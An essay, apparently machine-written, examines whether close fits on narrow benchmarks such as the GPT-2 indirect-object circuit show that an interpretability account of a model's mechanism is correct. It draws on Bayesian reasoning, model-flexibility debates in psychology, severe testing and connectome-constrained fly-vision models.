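# Does a Good Fit on a Narrow Benchmark Show That an Account of a Model's Internal Mechanism Is Correct?

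## The argument from a good fit to a correct mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. To explain a behaviour, researchers propose an account of which parts of the network matter for it and what those parts compute. They then run the network on a set of test cases and measure the fit, meaning how closely the account's predictions match what the network does. The set is usually a narrow benchmark, such as a few hundred prompts made from a handful of sentence templates. When the fit is close, they often conclude that the account is correct, but researchers disagree about how much a close fit proves.

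### What goes on inside a language model

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it fits as the next token. It computes these scores by turning each token in the text into a long list of numbers and passing the lists through a stack of layers, each of which adds to their values. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations. They vary with the text, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed after training.

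In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two kinds of parts. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For each position, a head computes how much information to take from each earlier position, and researchers say it "attends" to the positions from which it takes most. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the numbers at each position separately. Both kinds of parts add their outputs to a shared running total, so a researcher can change what one part contributes and see how that affects the answer. GPT-2 small, released by OpenAI in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 in all.

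A description of a model's behaviour covers only which outputs follow which inputs, while a claim about its mechanism concerns the steps in between. Someone who has memorised the times tables and someone who adds up eight sevens will both answer 56, and they may give the same answers throughout a test that stops at twelve times twelve. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that two networks with identical outputs can likewise carry out radically different computations. An account can be wrong about either the algorithm or its location in the network, which Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call the "what" and the "where" of a mechanistic explanation.

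### The circuit for indirect objects

One of the most studied accounts comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues examined how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification, or IOI, because Mary is the indirect object of the sentence. They built their prompts from 15 templates, which they filled with names from a list of 100 and with places and objects from lists of 20 common words. They measured success by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts this difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The task is still used, partly because it is easy to score. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose it because the right answer is a single token and the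 templates vary in controlled ways.

A simple algorithm suffices for these sentences. It finds all the names, drops any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 attention heads implement it.

Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output, using a technique they call path patching. For each head, they ran the model on an IOI prompt but replaced what the head sends directly to the output with what it produces on a sentence that has the same grammar but names three unrelated people, with no name repeated. If the margin dropped, the head was supplying information that the answer depends on. This picked out three heads in the later layers that attend strongly to "Mary" from the end of the sentence. To check that these heads copy names, the researchers calculated what each would write if it attended only to a given name.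 That name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Wang and colleagues then used path patching and found four heads that influence where these "name movers" attend. When they replaced the contribution of those four, the name movers attended more to "John". They next found the heads that supply input to the four. When they disabled all three name movers at once, the margin fell by only 5%, because other heads began to do the copying. They added eight of these to the circuit as backups.

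| Group of heads | Number | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", mark that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 4 | Supply the same signal by another route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Pass the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
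| Name mover | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name when the regular name movers are disabled |

A circuit here is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers say carries out one task. This one contains 1.1% of the model's attention heads, counting each head separately at each position in the text. It includes only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running throughout, and when they disabled every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

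### How researchers measure the fit

Ablating a component means disabling it by replacing its activity with zero, with an average over many inputs, or with its value on some other input. Wang and colleagues used averages over the sentences about three unrelated people, computed separately for each template, which removes the information about who is who but keeps the grammar. They then ablated every head outside the circuit and measured the margin again. It differed from the full model's margin of 3.56 by 0.46, or 13%, so they report that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

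Later work often uses a ratio instead. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define the faithfulness score as

F = (circuit margin − empty-circuit margin) / (full-model margin − empty-circuit margin)

where the empty circuit is the model with all its components ablated. Suppose the full model has a margin of 3.5, the empty circuit 0.5 and the proposed circuit 2.9. Then F = 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.8. A score of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and a score of 1 that its margin equals the model's. The score can also exceed 1, since a circuit may omit parts that pull the margin down, such as the negative name movers. By this formula the 26 heads score 0.956 with averages as the replacement values, according to Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*.

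Faithfulness measures how well a circuit performs on its own. To test whether a part of the network plays the role that an algorithm assigns to it, researchers use interchange interventions. They run the network on one input while setting some activations to the values they take on another. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls the first input the "base" and the second the "source". The software library *pyvene* (2024) illustrates this with "The capital of Spain is" as base and "The capital of Italy is" as source. If the swapped activations carry the country, the answer should change from Madrid to Rome. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of swaps after which the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Computing it requires an alignment map, a function that translates activations into the algorithm's variables. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports an IIA of 0.995 in GPT-2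 for the last step of the IOI algorithm, which it assigns to the name movers.

Probes and sparse autoencoders are also common in this literature. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to reconstruct activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers measure its fit by how closely the reconstructions match the original activations, or by how well the network performs when the reconstructions replace them.

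### Four premises and a conclusion

Each of these scores can feed the same argument. Researchers seldom write it out, but in full it would run as follows.

1. The score measures real agreement between the account and the system.
2. A wrong account would probably not have agreed so closely.
3. No incompatible account agrees as well.
4. The test cases represent everything that the account claims to cover.

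Therefore the account is correct.

The second and third premises look alike, but the argument needs both. Read strictly, the third would almost establish the conclusion by itself. The true account should fit at least as well as any other, so if no incompatible account fits as well as the proposed one, the proposed one is true. But researchers can't try every rival. They can only show that the rivals they tried did worse, so the second premise has to cover the accounts nobody thought of. It does this with a claim about how hard the test was to pass, and because that claim is probabilistic, the conclusion is too.

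Careful researchers have good reasons to like this argument. They can measure how well an account agrees with a model's behavior, and a mismatch counts against even an elegant account. If the 26 heads had produced no margin between "Mary" and "John", that result would have refuted the claim that they suffice for the task. Measuring agreement also lets separate research groups compare their work. Mueller and colleagues run two public leaderboards, one of which ranks methods by their faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition run on the same basis. Before such standards existed, researchers often compared methods using one-off evaluations.

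Researchers also rarely rely on the argument's four lines alone. *MechRL* (2026), which trains software agents to find circuits, accepts that a circuit can reach high faithfulness and still be an artefact of the agent's reward. It therefore also checks whether ablating the circuit destroys the behaviour and whether a random circuit of the same size fails to reproduce it. The second check supports premise 2 only weakly, because the wrong accounts that researchers might actually believe come from a search that selects for fit, whereas random circuits do not. A third check is whether the agents recover components that human analysts had already identified. Recovering them, the paper holds, "shows the circuit captures the real mechanism". This assumes that the published circuits are correct, but the evidence for those circuits comes partly from the same kind of score.

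### Four separate ways to fail

Each premise can be false while the other three hold, and the IOI circuit is enough to show how.

The score of 0.956 depends on what the researcher puts in place of the ablated heads. When Zhang and colleagues used values from individual sentences instead of averages, the same 26 heads scored 0.644. Neither number is a mistake, but they cannot both be the degree to which the circuit agrees with the model. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such scores at least rank circuits correctly. For pairs of equally large circuits for the same task, they compared faithfulness, measured by how close the circuit's whole output distribution came to the model's, with how often each circuit gave the model's answer on fresh prompts. The published IOI circuit gave the model's answer 99% of the time. Yet among circuits from four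 automated search methods, the circuit with the better faithfulness score matched fewer answers in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. This is partly because ablation changes the inputs of the remaining components, so a circuit may score well because it works well with the replacement values. When Geng and colleagues restored some of the original signals, 96 of 100 selected reversals disappeared. They also counted the matching answers under ablation, so their result shows only that two reasonable measures of agreement can disagree about which circuit is better.

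Premise 2 fails when the test is too easy. In the extreme case of a single prompt, a circuit may match the model's output there but compute a vastly different function everywhere else, as *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) observes. More prompts help only if they differ in ways that would expose a wrong account. A thousand sentences that differ only in their names may add very little evidence.

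Two rules for the IOI task bear on the third premise. One is grammatical: output the name that is not the subject of the last clause. The other, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the circuit, is to output the name that occurs only once. The two rules give the same answer on every prompt from their templates, so the model's choice of name on those prompts cannot favour either. To separate the rules, Wang and colleagues inserted a remark such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives Mary the drink, so that both names occurred twice. The model then preferred "John", the wrong name, 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John had no such effect. This is good evidence that repetition matters, and it came from using the account to predict something new. But the model still got most of these sentences right, which a pure repetition rule does not explain, and Wang and colleagues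 say they do not fully understand why.

Different sets of heads can also fit about equally well. Wang and colleagues tried a smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, and found its faithfulness comparable to that of the full one. They had already learned from the backup heads that a faithful circuit can leave out parts that the model uses, so they also tested completeness by knocking out the same heads in the circuit and the model and checking whether the two still agreed. Most of these knockouts favoured the full circuit. But a search for the most damaging knockouts found gaps between circuit and model of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin, and both circuits did about equally badly. Méloux and colleagues, who found many perfectly fitting circuits in very small networks, think that the field tacitly assumes its explanations are unique.

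*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes a more general, philosophical version of this point. It describes two models that predict a natural phenomenon equally well, only one of which shares its structure. A scientist who accepts the right model has a true belief only by luck, because the same evidence would have supported the wrong one. No way of weighting or combining the scores can identify the right model if both do equally well on all of them. This conclusion is hard to avoid if such a pair of models is possible, but only experiments can show whether a given benchmark allows one.

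Premise 4 concerns scope. Fifteen templates with one-token names cover few of the ways English marks an indirect object. Zhang and colleagues report that even within this task, when GPT-2 small picks the wrong name, the circuit mostly fails to give the same answer. Mueller and colleagues guard against one kind of narrowness by keeping a private test set with names and objects that are not in the public data. Wang and colleagues ran the model on repeated sequences of random tokens. Two of the three duplicate token heads were among the three heads in the model that attended most strongly to a token's earlier occurrence, so their role extends well beyond the template sentences. The third did not show this pattern on random tokens. In ordinary text it attended mostly to the current token, and to an earlier occurrence when that token was a repeated name.

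## How much a good fit should raise confidence

Premise 2 holds that a wrong account would probably not have agreed so closely. Psychologists were arguing about this long before anyone looked for circuits in language models, because many of their theories are equations with free parameters: numbers that the theory leaves open and that researchers adjust until the equations match the data. Roberts and Pashler (2000), in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, called it a mistake to believe such a theory because it fits closely. A good fit, they argued, leaves out three things that a reader needs to know:

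- the flexibility of the theory, meaning how much it could not have fitted
- the variability of the data, which determines how firmly they rule out what the theory could not fit
- the likelihood of other outcomes, since the theory may have been able to fit every plausible one

Suppose a theory of how people learn a skill can fit any curve on which people get faster with practice, but none on which they get slower. Its fit to data from people who got faster is weak evidence for the theory, because nobody expected them to get slower. The evidence is even weaker if the times vary so much from trial to trial that a curve on which people get slightly slower would have fit the data just as well.

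Psychology has cases of such flexibility. *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest and Martin, 2023) quotes the psychologist Dominic Massaro on connectionist models, which are neural networks that serve as theories of the mind. Massaro observed in 1988 that a single connectionist model could simulate results that implied mutually exclusive psychological processes. The model would have matched people whichever process they used, so the match could not show which one it was.

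In Roberts and Pashler's view, a better test starts by working out which results the theory allows. The researcher then checks how firmly the data agree with those limits, and whether other plausible results would have violated them. The same questions apply to circuits. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so a search for the group that best reproduces its behaviour has 2^144, or about 2 × 10^43, groups to choose from. With so many candidates, a group could fit well for the wrong reasons, though this is not guaranteed, and readers cannot tell from the best group's score alone how hard it was to achieve.

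### The same fit with different odds

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much depends on the missing information. Write H for "the account is right" and F for "the account fits". Then

P(H | F) = P(H) × P(F | H) / [P(H) × P(F | H) + P(not H) × P(F | not H)]

where P(F | H) is the chance of a fit if the account is right. Suppose a researcher gives the account a 20% chance before the test and expects a right account to fit 95% of the time. If a wrong account would have fitted 70% of the time, a good fit raises the probability to 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.56), or about 0.25. If a wrong account would have fitted only 5% of the time, the probability becomes 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.04), or about 0.83.

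| Chance that a wrong account fits | Probability after a fit | Probability after a misfit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.01 |

The account fits equally well in every row of the table's middle column. A higher score should raise confidence in an account only if wrong accounts reach it less often than right ones, so a faithfulness score of 0.99 may be no better evidence than one of 0.90.

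The chance that a wrong account fits is an average over many wrong accounts, so it can be low even if one of them would usually fit. If the 80% that the researcher gives to wrong accounts consists of 10% for a close rival that would fit 95% of the time and 70% for others that would fit 5% of the time, a good fit raises the proposed account's probability only to 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.095 + 0.035), or about 0.59. Repeating the test on similar cases eliminates the others but not the close rival, so the probability can't rise above two thirds however many prompts the researcher adds.

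### Whether theories should start from good fits

Roberts and Pashler also wrote that they knew of no theory that had rested mainly on good fits and had gone on to produce demonstrable progress. Rodgers and Rowe (2002) replied in a comment titled *Theory development should begin (but not end) with good empirical fits*. They offered six theories as counterexamples, three from psychology and three from other sciences, including the work of the astronomer Johannes Kepler.

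In their *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler found flaws in the three psychological examples. They accepted the other three as good science but argued that they were not counterexamples, because it was clear in each case how the data might have contradicted the theory. For example, Kepler held that planets move in ellipses. Ellipses come in many shapes, but a planet could have followed countless paths that no ellipse matches.

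This reply makes the historical claim easier to defend but less interesting. If "supported by good fits alone" covers only theories that nobody could see how to refute, the definition excludes Kepler's success. A shortage of successes among the remaining theories also proves little unless someone counts how often theories with other kinds of support succeed. But the exchange does clarify the standard, since Roberts and Pashler don't object to a good fit when the theory could easily have failed to fit the data.

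Rodgers and Rowe's advice also holds up if "begin" means that a theory must fit before it deserves further work. In the second row of the table, a fit raises the probability only from 0.20 to 0.25, but a misfit lowers it to 0.04. An easy test can therefore be a useful filter even though passing it means little. The problem is treating a pass as a real achievement. In a later Science 2.0 post, *Thorstein Veblen and Experimental Psychology*, Roberts wrote that the practice continued and called it worse than useless for this reason.

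A more recent defence of fitting data is *No need to be indirect*, by Vanhasbroeck, Yu and Ariens (2025). They accept that theories should make risky predictions, but they think psychologists who test only for general patterns throw away useful information. In their example, four models of how people make decisions produce the same difference in average response time between two conditions. In the first, every response shifts by the same amount. The second mixes fast guesses with deliberate answers, the third has evidence build up to a threshold, and the fourth produces occasional very long delays. The full distributions of response times have a different shape under each model, so three of the four would fail to fit them closely. A close fit to all the response times would therefore be much better evidence than a close fit to their average.

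### Why flexible models fit best

When data contain random error, a flexible model can fit them better than the process that produced them. Consider three formulas for a quantity that declines with time t:

1. y = (1 + t)^−a
2. y = (b + t)^−a
3. y = (1 + bt)^−a

Setting b to 1 turns either of the last two formulas into the first, so they can always fit at least as well, and the extra parameter can also fit random error. In a simulation with 1,000 noisy data sets from each formula, the first formula never fit its own data best. The second fit best on 38% of those sets and the third on 62%. With a penalty for each free parameter, the first formula scored best on 79% of its own sets, and with a penalty that also reflects how the parameters enter the equation, it scored best on 86%.

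These penalties estimate generalisation, which is how well a model would fit new samples from the same process. Generalisation is a better basis for choosing between models than fit to the original sample, because a model that also fits the random error in that sample, which statisticians call overfitting, predicts new samples less well.

A trained network normally gives the same scores each time it receives the same prompt, so interpretability researchers have little measurement noise. But they still test only a sample of prompts, and a search for the best circuit can select one that fits partly because of chance features of that sample. Testing the circuit on new prompts guards against this, but it doesn't rule out a different account that fits about as well.

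### An invalid argument that can still be good evidence

Guest and Martin object to the logic of the inference. They turned sentences from research that compares artificial neural networks with brains into formal arguments and found a common pattern: if a model correlates with human behaviour or brain activity, then it does what humans do; the model correlates; therefore it does what humans do. The form is valid, but Guest and Martin think nobody really believes the first premise, since very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

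Researchers do believe the converse, that if a model does what humans do, it will correlate with the human data. The interpretability version would be that if the mechanism matches, the scores match. Matching scores don't then prove that the mechanism matches, and inferring that they do is the error logicians call affirming the consequent. A street gets wet when it rains, but a wet street does not prove that it rained, because someone may have washed it. Guest and Martin give the example of two mantelpiece clocks that look identical and show the same time, though one runs on clockwork and the other is digital. Nobody could tell which is which by watching the hands, however long they watched.

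A good fit can still make an account more probable. A wet street makes it more likely that it has rained, provided that streets are wet more often when it has rained than when it hasn't. Similarly, if F is the good fit and H is the hypothesis that the account is correct, F raises the probability of H if and only if P(F | H) is greater than P(F | not H). The conditional that Guest and Martin endorse gives only P(F | H). In the clock example, the two probabilities are equal, so showing the correct time is no evidence that a clock runs on clockwork.

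Guest and Martin say that probabilistic versions of the argument face the same constraints, because their premises must also be true of the world. This objection is fair against a premise such as "a model that correlates with the brain probably works like the brain", which assumes most of what the researcher wants to show. Researchers who use Bayes' theorem can replace that premise with an estimate of how often wrong accounts fit, which they can sometimes get, for instance by running the same analysis on a network with random weights. The argument's form alone is not a reason to reject it, because most evidence in physics supports theories through arguments of the same form.

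Guest and Martin make a more damaging point about how researchers treat failures. Small changes to a photograph, invisible to people, can make a network classify a panda as a gibbon. Guest and Martin observe that researchers seldom conclude from this that the network does not see as humans do. Researchers usually conclude that it needs different training or a different design, and some suggest that the errors are human-like after all. But a match can count in a model's favour only if a mismatch would count against it. The probability before a test must equal the average of the two possible probabilities after it, weighted by how likely each result is. In the second row of the table that average is 0.75 × 0.253 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.20. Someone who would stay at 0.20 after a misfit therefore can't justify moving up after a fit. It can be reasonable to give up one model and keep the broader approach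 behind it, but then the model's successes are equally weak evidence about the approach.

### Predicting a result and accommodating it

Many scientists are more impressed when a theory predicts a result than when someone builds the theory to fit a known result (what philosophers call accommodation). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) illustrates this with a thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites the irregular sequence of heads and tails, and predicts that the next flip will be heads. Another person writes down the same 100 outcomes before the first flip, and the first 99 are correct. Almost everyone would trust the second person more about the last flip.

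The intuition also appears in judgements about honesty. *State of the field*, a review of the debate, points out that a scientist who falsely claims to have predicted a result seems to be pretending that her theory has better support than it does. That makes sense only if accommodating a result supports a theory less than predicting it.

The best objection is that evidence does not change because of when someone collected it. Both people in the thought experiment put forward the same theory, and the same 99 flips agree with it. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill thought it strange that scientists gave weight to successful predictions, which he considered suitable for impressing the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes later explained why the order might seem to matter. People who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, and that reason provides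 the extra support, so a mere guess is no better supported for having been made first.

The dates themselves don't matter, as the objection says, but how the two people arrived at their sequences does. The first person recited flips already seen, which would have given a perfect match with any sequence, so the match is no reason to trust that person about the next flip. The second person committed to one sequence out of 2^99, and the chance of getting it right by luck is about 1.6 × 10^−30. Someone who knew this about both methods would not need to know the dates. The philosopher Marc Lange changed the example so that the flips strictly alternate between tails and heads. Both people then predict tails for the next flip, and we trust them almost equally, even though only one of them predicted the earlier flips, because the pattern is simple enough that nobody suspects the watcher of merely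 reciting.

### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has made this idea a general standard. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, requires that a claim agree with the data and that it would very probably not have passed the test so well if it were false. A test that meets the second condition is severe. Under a weaker version, in *Statistical Science and Philosophy of Science* (2014), agreement is no evidence if the test would probably have produced agreement that good even if the claim were false. If 70% counts as "probably", the fit in the second row of the table is no evidence by this standard. By Bayes' theorem it is very weak evidence, so the difference hardly matters in practice.

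A claim can pass a severe test on the same data used to produce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives Mayo's example of someone who averages the SAT scores of a class and then claims that the class has that average. The procedure would have produced a matching claim whatever the scores were. But this particular claim could not have matched the scores if it were false, so it has passed the most severe test possible.

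The philosopher John Worrall has explained when data can support a theory built from them. Light from a sodium lamp makes bright and dark bands after passing through two slits, and a physicist who accepts the wave theory can calculate the light's wavelength from the bands. The bands are good evidence for that wavelength if light is a wave, but they are not evidence for the wave theory itself, because the physicist used them only to fill in a number the theory had left open.

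Circuits have a similar structure. The broad claim is that a small group of heads performs a task by a certain rule, and researchers use the data to choose the heads. Assuming the broad claim is true, a good score on the prompts that guided the choice supports these heads over others. The score supports the broad claim itself only to the extent that the search could have failed to find a small group that scored well. Wang and colleagues' test with the extra "Mary" was stronger evidence for the repetition rule, because they had not used its result to choose the heads.

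A good fit should also raise confidence less when researchers tried many accounts before finding one that fitted. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a study that compared many features of infant care, such as nursing, weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting. The study found several high correlations, but with so many comparisons some were likely to appear by chance. Similarly, if a research team tries 20 wrong accounts, each with an independent 5% chance of fitting, the chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A reader who hears only about the account that fitted will think it passed a hard test.

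Mayo criticises the Bayes factor, a popular statistic, for ignoring how many hypotheses a researcher tried. The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another, so trying other hypotheses doesn't change it. It can also favour a poorly tested claim because the rival fits the data very badly. One white swan refutes "all swans are black", so the Bayes factor for "90% of swans are white" over that rival is infinite, even though one swan barely tests the 90% figure. Mayo acknowledges that this is a problem for tests based on Bayes factors, not for Bayesian reasoning in general.

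A Bayesian can allow for the search by giving each candidate a lower starting probability. If at most one of 20 candidates is right, and there is a 20% chance that the right one is among them, each starts at 1%. Passing a test that wrong accounts pass 5% of the time raises a candidate to about 16%, or to 19% if the other 19 all failed. A single account that started at 20% would reach 83% by passing the same test. Mayo instead treats the search as a problem with the test, but on either approach a reader needs to find out how many accounts the team tried.

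Most of the apparent advantage of prediction therefore comes from a difference in flexibility. Only someone who already knows the result can adjust a theory, or choose among many, until one fits it. In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober similarly suggest that accommodation, or fitting a theory to known results, is a bad method only when researchers don't protect themselves against overfitting.

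The philosopher Roger White thinks that predicting a result would keep some advantage over fitting it afterward, even for a reader who knew everything the scientists knew. He argues that nobody can fully judge how reliable the methods behind a theory are, and that successful predictions are evidence that they are reliable. The advantage is larger for ordinary readers, who know much less. If a paper does not list the circuits, templates and replacement values its authors tried, a successful advance prediction is one of the few signs readers have that the fit did not come from trying many options and reporting the best.

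## Models with few or fixed parameters

Readers who cannot find out how many accounts a team tried can often still count the free parameters in the published one, and a small count seems reassuring. A straight line has two free parameters and would not pass close to most sets of 100 measurements, so a close fit is informative. A polynomial with 100 free coefficients can pass exactly through any 100 measurements taken at different times, so its perfect fit is not evidence that it is right. The case looks stronger still when outside measurements have fixed most of a model's numbers, because nobody could have adjusted them to improve the fit. If a model with so little freedom matches data that played no part in building it, it has passed the kind of risky test that Roberts and Pashler asked for.

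This argument works if the constraints rule out results that might have occurred. Using few parameters, or fixing them at measured values, does not guarantee this.

### One number that can match any data

Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, gives a smooth formula with a single free parameter, α, that can match any finite list of numbers between 0 and 1:

y = sin²(2^(xτ) × arcsin √α)

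Here x is the position in the list (0, 1, 2 and so on), and τ is a whole number, chosen in advance, that sets the precision. Rescaling can turn any finite data set into such a list, so the formula can match any finite data set. Boué found values of α for which the formula produces drawings of animals, small colour pictures and a recording of a man saying "Hello world".

The method stores the data in the digits of one long number. Suppose the list is 0.31, 0.87, 0.45. Joining the digits in order gives 0.318745, which is close to the first value. Multiplying this number by 100 and dropping the whole-number part gives 0.8745, which is close to the second. Multiplying the original number by 10,000 instead and dropping the whole-number part gives 0.45, the third.

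Boué does the same in binary, with τ digits for each value, so that multiplying by 2^τ moves on to the next value. The sine hides this digit shifting. A sine wave repeats after every full turn, so whole turns make no difference, just like the whole-number part in the decimal example. Boué first converts each value to the fraction of a turn whose squared sine equals that value, then joins the digits of these fractions into one long number. α is the squared sine of that many turns. In the formula, arcsin √α recovers the stored angle, the power of 2 shifts its digits, and sin² turns the result back into a data point. The error is always less than 2π/2^τ, so a large enough τ makes the fit as close as desired.

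To encode 50 random values at 8 binary digits each, α needs 400 binary digits, or about 120 decimal ones. α then contains as much information as the values at that precision, so fitting them does not help the formula predict new ones. In Boué's example using the S&P 500 share index, a value of α with about 230 decimal digits reproduced 95 daily prices, but the formula gave random values after that.

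Nobody would propose this formula as a theory, and it stops working at ordinary precision. A standard 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits, enough for only six values of 8 binary digits each. The formula still has only one parameter, so this limit comes from the number of digits in that parameter. Boué suggests judging models by measures based on data compression, such as minimum description length, which takes into account the information needed to write a model down.

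Ordinary formulas show a milder version of the problem. Two of the earlier formulas for a declining quantity had the same two parameters, a and b, yet one more often gave the best fit to noisy data generated by the one-parameter formula. Counting parameters can also exaggerate flexibility. The formula y = (a + b + c)x has three free parameters but can only produce straight lines through the origin.

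### Wiring from the wrong animal

Fixing parameters by measurement can fail in a similar way. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) used the connectome (the map of connections between neurons) of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, to control a simulated fruit fly. They fed random mixtures of signals from 148 sensors on the fly's body into the worm's sensory neurons. They did not train the worm's connections, only a separate network that turned the activity of its motor neurons into commands for the fly's six legs. Although worms have no legs, the simulated fly walked very realistically.

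The measured wiring did little to limit how the fly could walk, because the trained network could learn to compensate for it. Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network could have worked as well as the worm's, though they do not report trying one. To judge whether a measured constraint makes a good fit more impressive, a reader has to know how well the free parts of the model could have done without it.

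### A fly model with 734 free parameters

Flyvis, a simulation of the motion-detecting part of the fruit fly's visual system, is a much better case. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) introduced it with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and 1,513,231 connections, all based on the fly's connectome. Only 734 parameters remained free. Of these, 604 scale the strength of the connections from one cell type to another, and 130 set how quickly each type responds and how active it is at rest.

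They also calculated how many free parameters they would have had with fewer constraints:

| Constraint added at each step | Free parameters |
|---|---|
| None: any neuron may connect to any other | 2,196,421,955 |
| The wiring repeats across the eye, and cells of one type share their properties | 3,046,355 |
| Connections reach at most five columns of the eye's grid | 384,605 |
| Only the 604 observed pairings of cell types connect | about 55,000 |
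| Within a pairing, strength is proportional to the number of synapses | 734 |

The two largest reductions, by factors of about 720 and 75, come from assuming that the wiring repeats and that connection strength scales with the number of synapses. Both are reasonable, but neither is a measurement of how strongly one neuron drives another.

Lappalainen and colleagues trained the model on clips from the animated film *Sintel* to estimate optic flow, the speed and direction of movement at each point in the image. They used no recordings from living neurons. A separate trained network, the decoder, computes the estimate using only the simulated neurons' activity at the current moment. Detecting motion requires comparing the present with the past, so the decoder can't do it alone. The network that moved the sphinx's legs had far more freedom to compensate.

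The researchers trained 50 copies of the model, which ended up with different parameter values, and compared them with recordings from 26 earlier studies. Some neurons in the fly respond more to light getting brighter and others to light getting darker. Experiments had established this preference for 32 cell types, and the median prediction of the copies was right for all 32. The copy that did best on the motion task was right for 30. The model also reproduced the finding that T4 cells detect moving bright edges and T5 cells detect moving dark ones, while the cells that provide their input do not detect motion. One clear error was that the model predicted the opposite response to a flash from the one recorded in real Tm4 cells.

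Guessing would get all 32 preferences right about once in four billion attempts if the predictions were independent, but they probably are not, since many of these cells are connected. When Lappalainen and colleagues gave the 734 parameters random values, the model still predicted the brightness preferences accurately. Its accuracy therefore comes from the wiring, including which connections excite and which inhibit, and is little evidence that the trained values are correct.

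With random parameter values, however, the model predicted poorly which cells detect motion and in which direction. It also predicted this poorly after training if it was built only from data on which cell types connect, not which individual cells do. Lappalainen and colleagues used these failures to show that both the detailed wiring and the training mattered for these predictions.

The trained copies differed, however. T4 cells come in four subtypes, each of which prefers a different direction of motion. The T4c subtype prefers upward motion in living flies. It did so in one group of copies, but it preferred downward motion in a second group and had no preference in a third. The groups' average errors on the motion task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively. The group with the lowest error matched living flies, which suggested that researchers could use task performance to pick the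 correct mechanism. But the first two groups' errors differ by less than 0.4%. In *Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling*, Karaneen, Schomburg and Chklovskii (2026) trained new sets of copies under nominally identical conditions. The group with the lowest error did not reliably match the recordings, and small changes in performance could reorder the groups.

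### Does the wiring explain the behaviour?

A connectome could also help by making the task easier to learn. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, tested this by comparing flyvis with randomly wired versions that had the same numbers of neurons, connections and free parameters. When both networks were trained from scratch, their errors differed by only 0.002, in favour of the random network. The real wiring had a much lower error, 0.514 against 0.698 after five training steps, when both networks started from parameter values that earlier training had adapted to the real wiring.

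The random network still had slightly more neural activity. That difference disappeared in a stricter control that kept each neuron's original numbers of incoming and outgoing connections. This control is weaker than it sounds, because Dhiman's 250,000 swaps of two connections each left at least two thirds of the original connections in place. The study also stopped after ten training steps, while Lappalainen and colleagues trained for about 250,000 steps. The study removes one argument for the importance of the wiring, but it did not test whether a fully trained random network would predict the recordings.

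In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) asked more broadly which conclusions about flyvis still hold when the comparison changes. Dhawan compared the 50 trained copies of flyvis with convolutional networks, a standard design for processing images, trained on the same task without any fly wiring. The smallest network had 8,161 parameters, the same number as flyvis and its decoder together, and the largest had 988,418.

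The first comparison used an illusion called reverse-phi. When a moving pattern swaps light and dark at every step, flies respond as if it were moving backward. Many copies of flyvis responded the same way, but the number depended heavily on the pattern's speed and spacing. With narrow stripes, it ranged from 14 to 46 of the 50 copies. The convolutional networks also did this under some of the same conditions, including all five networks of the smallest size at one speed. A fly-like response to this illusion therefore isn't evidence that a model is wired like a fly's visual system.

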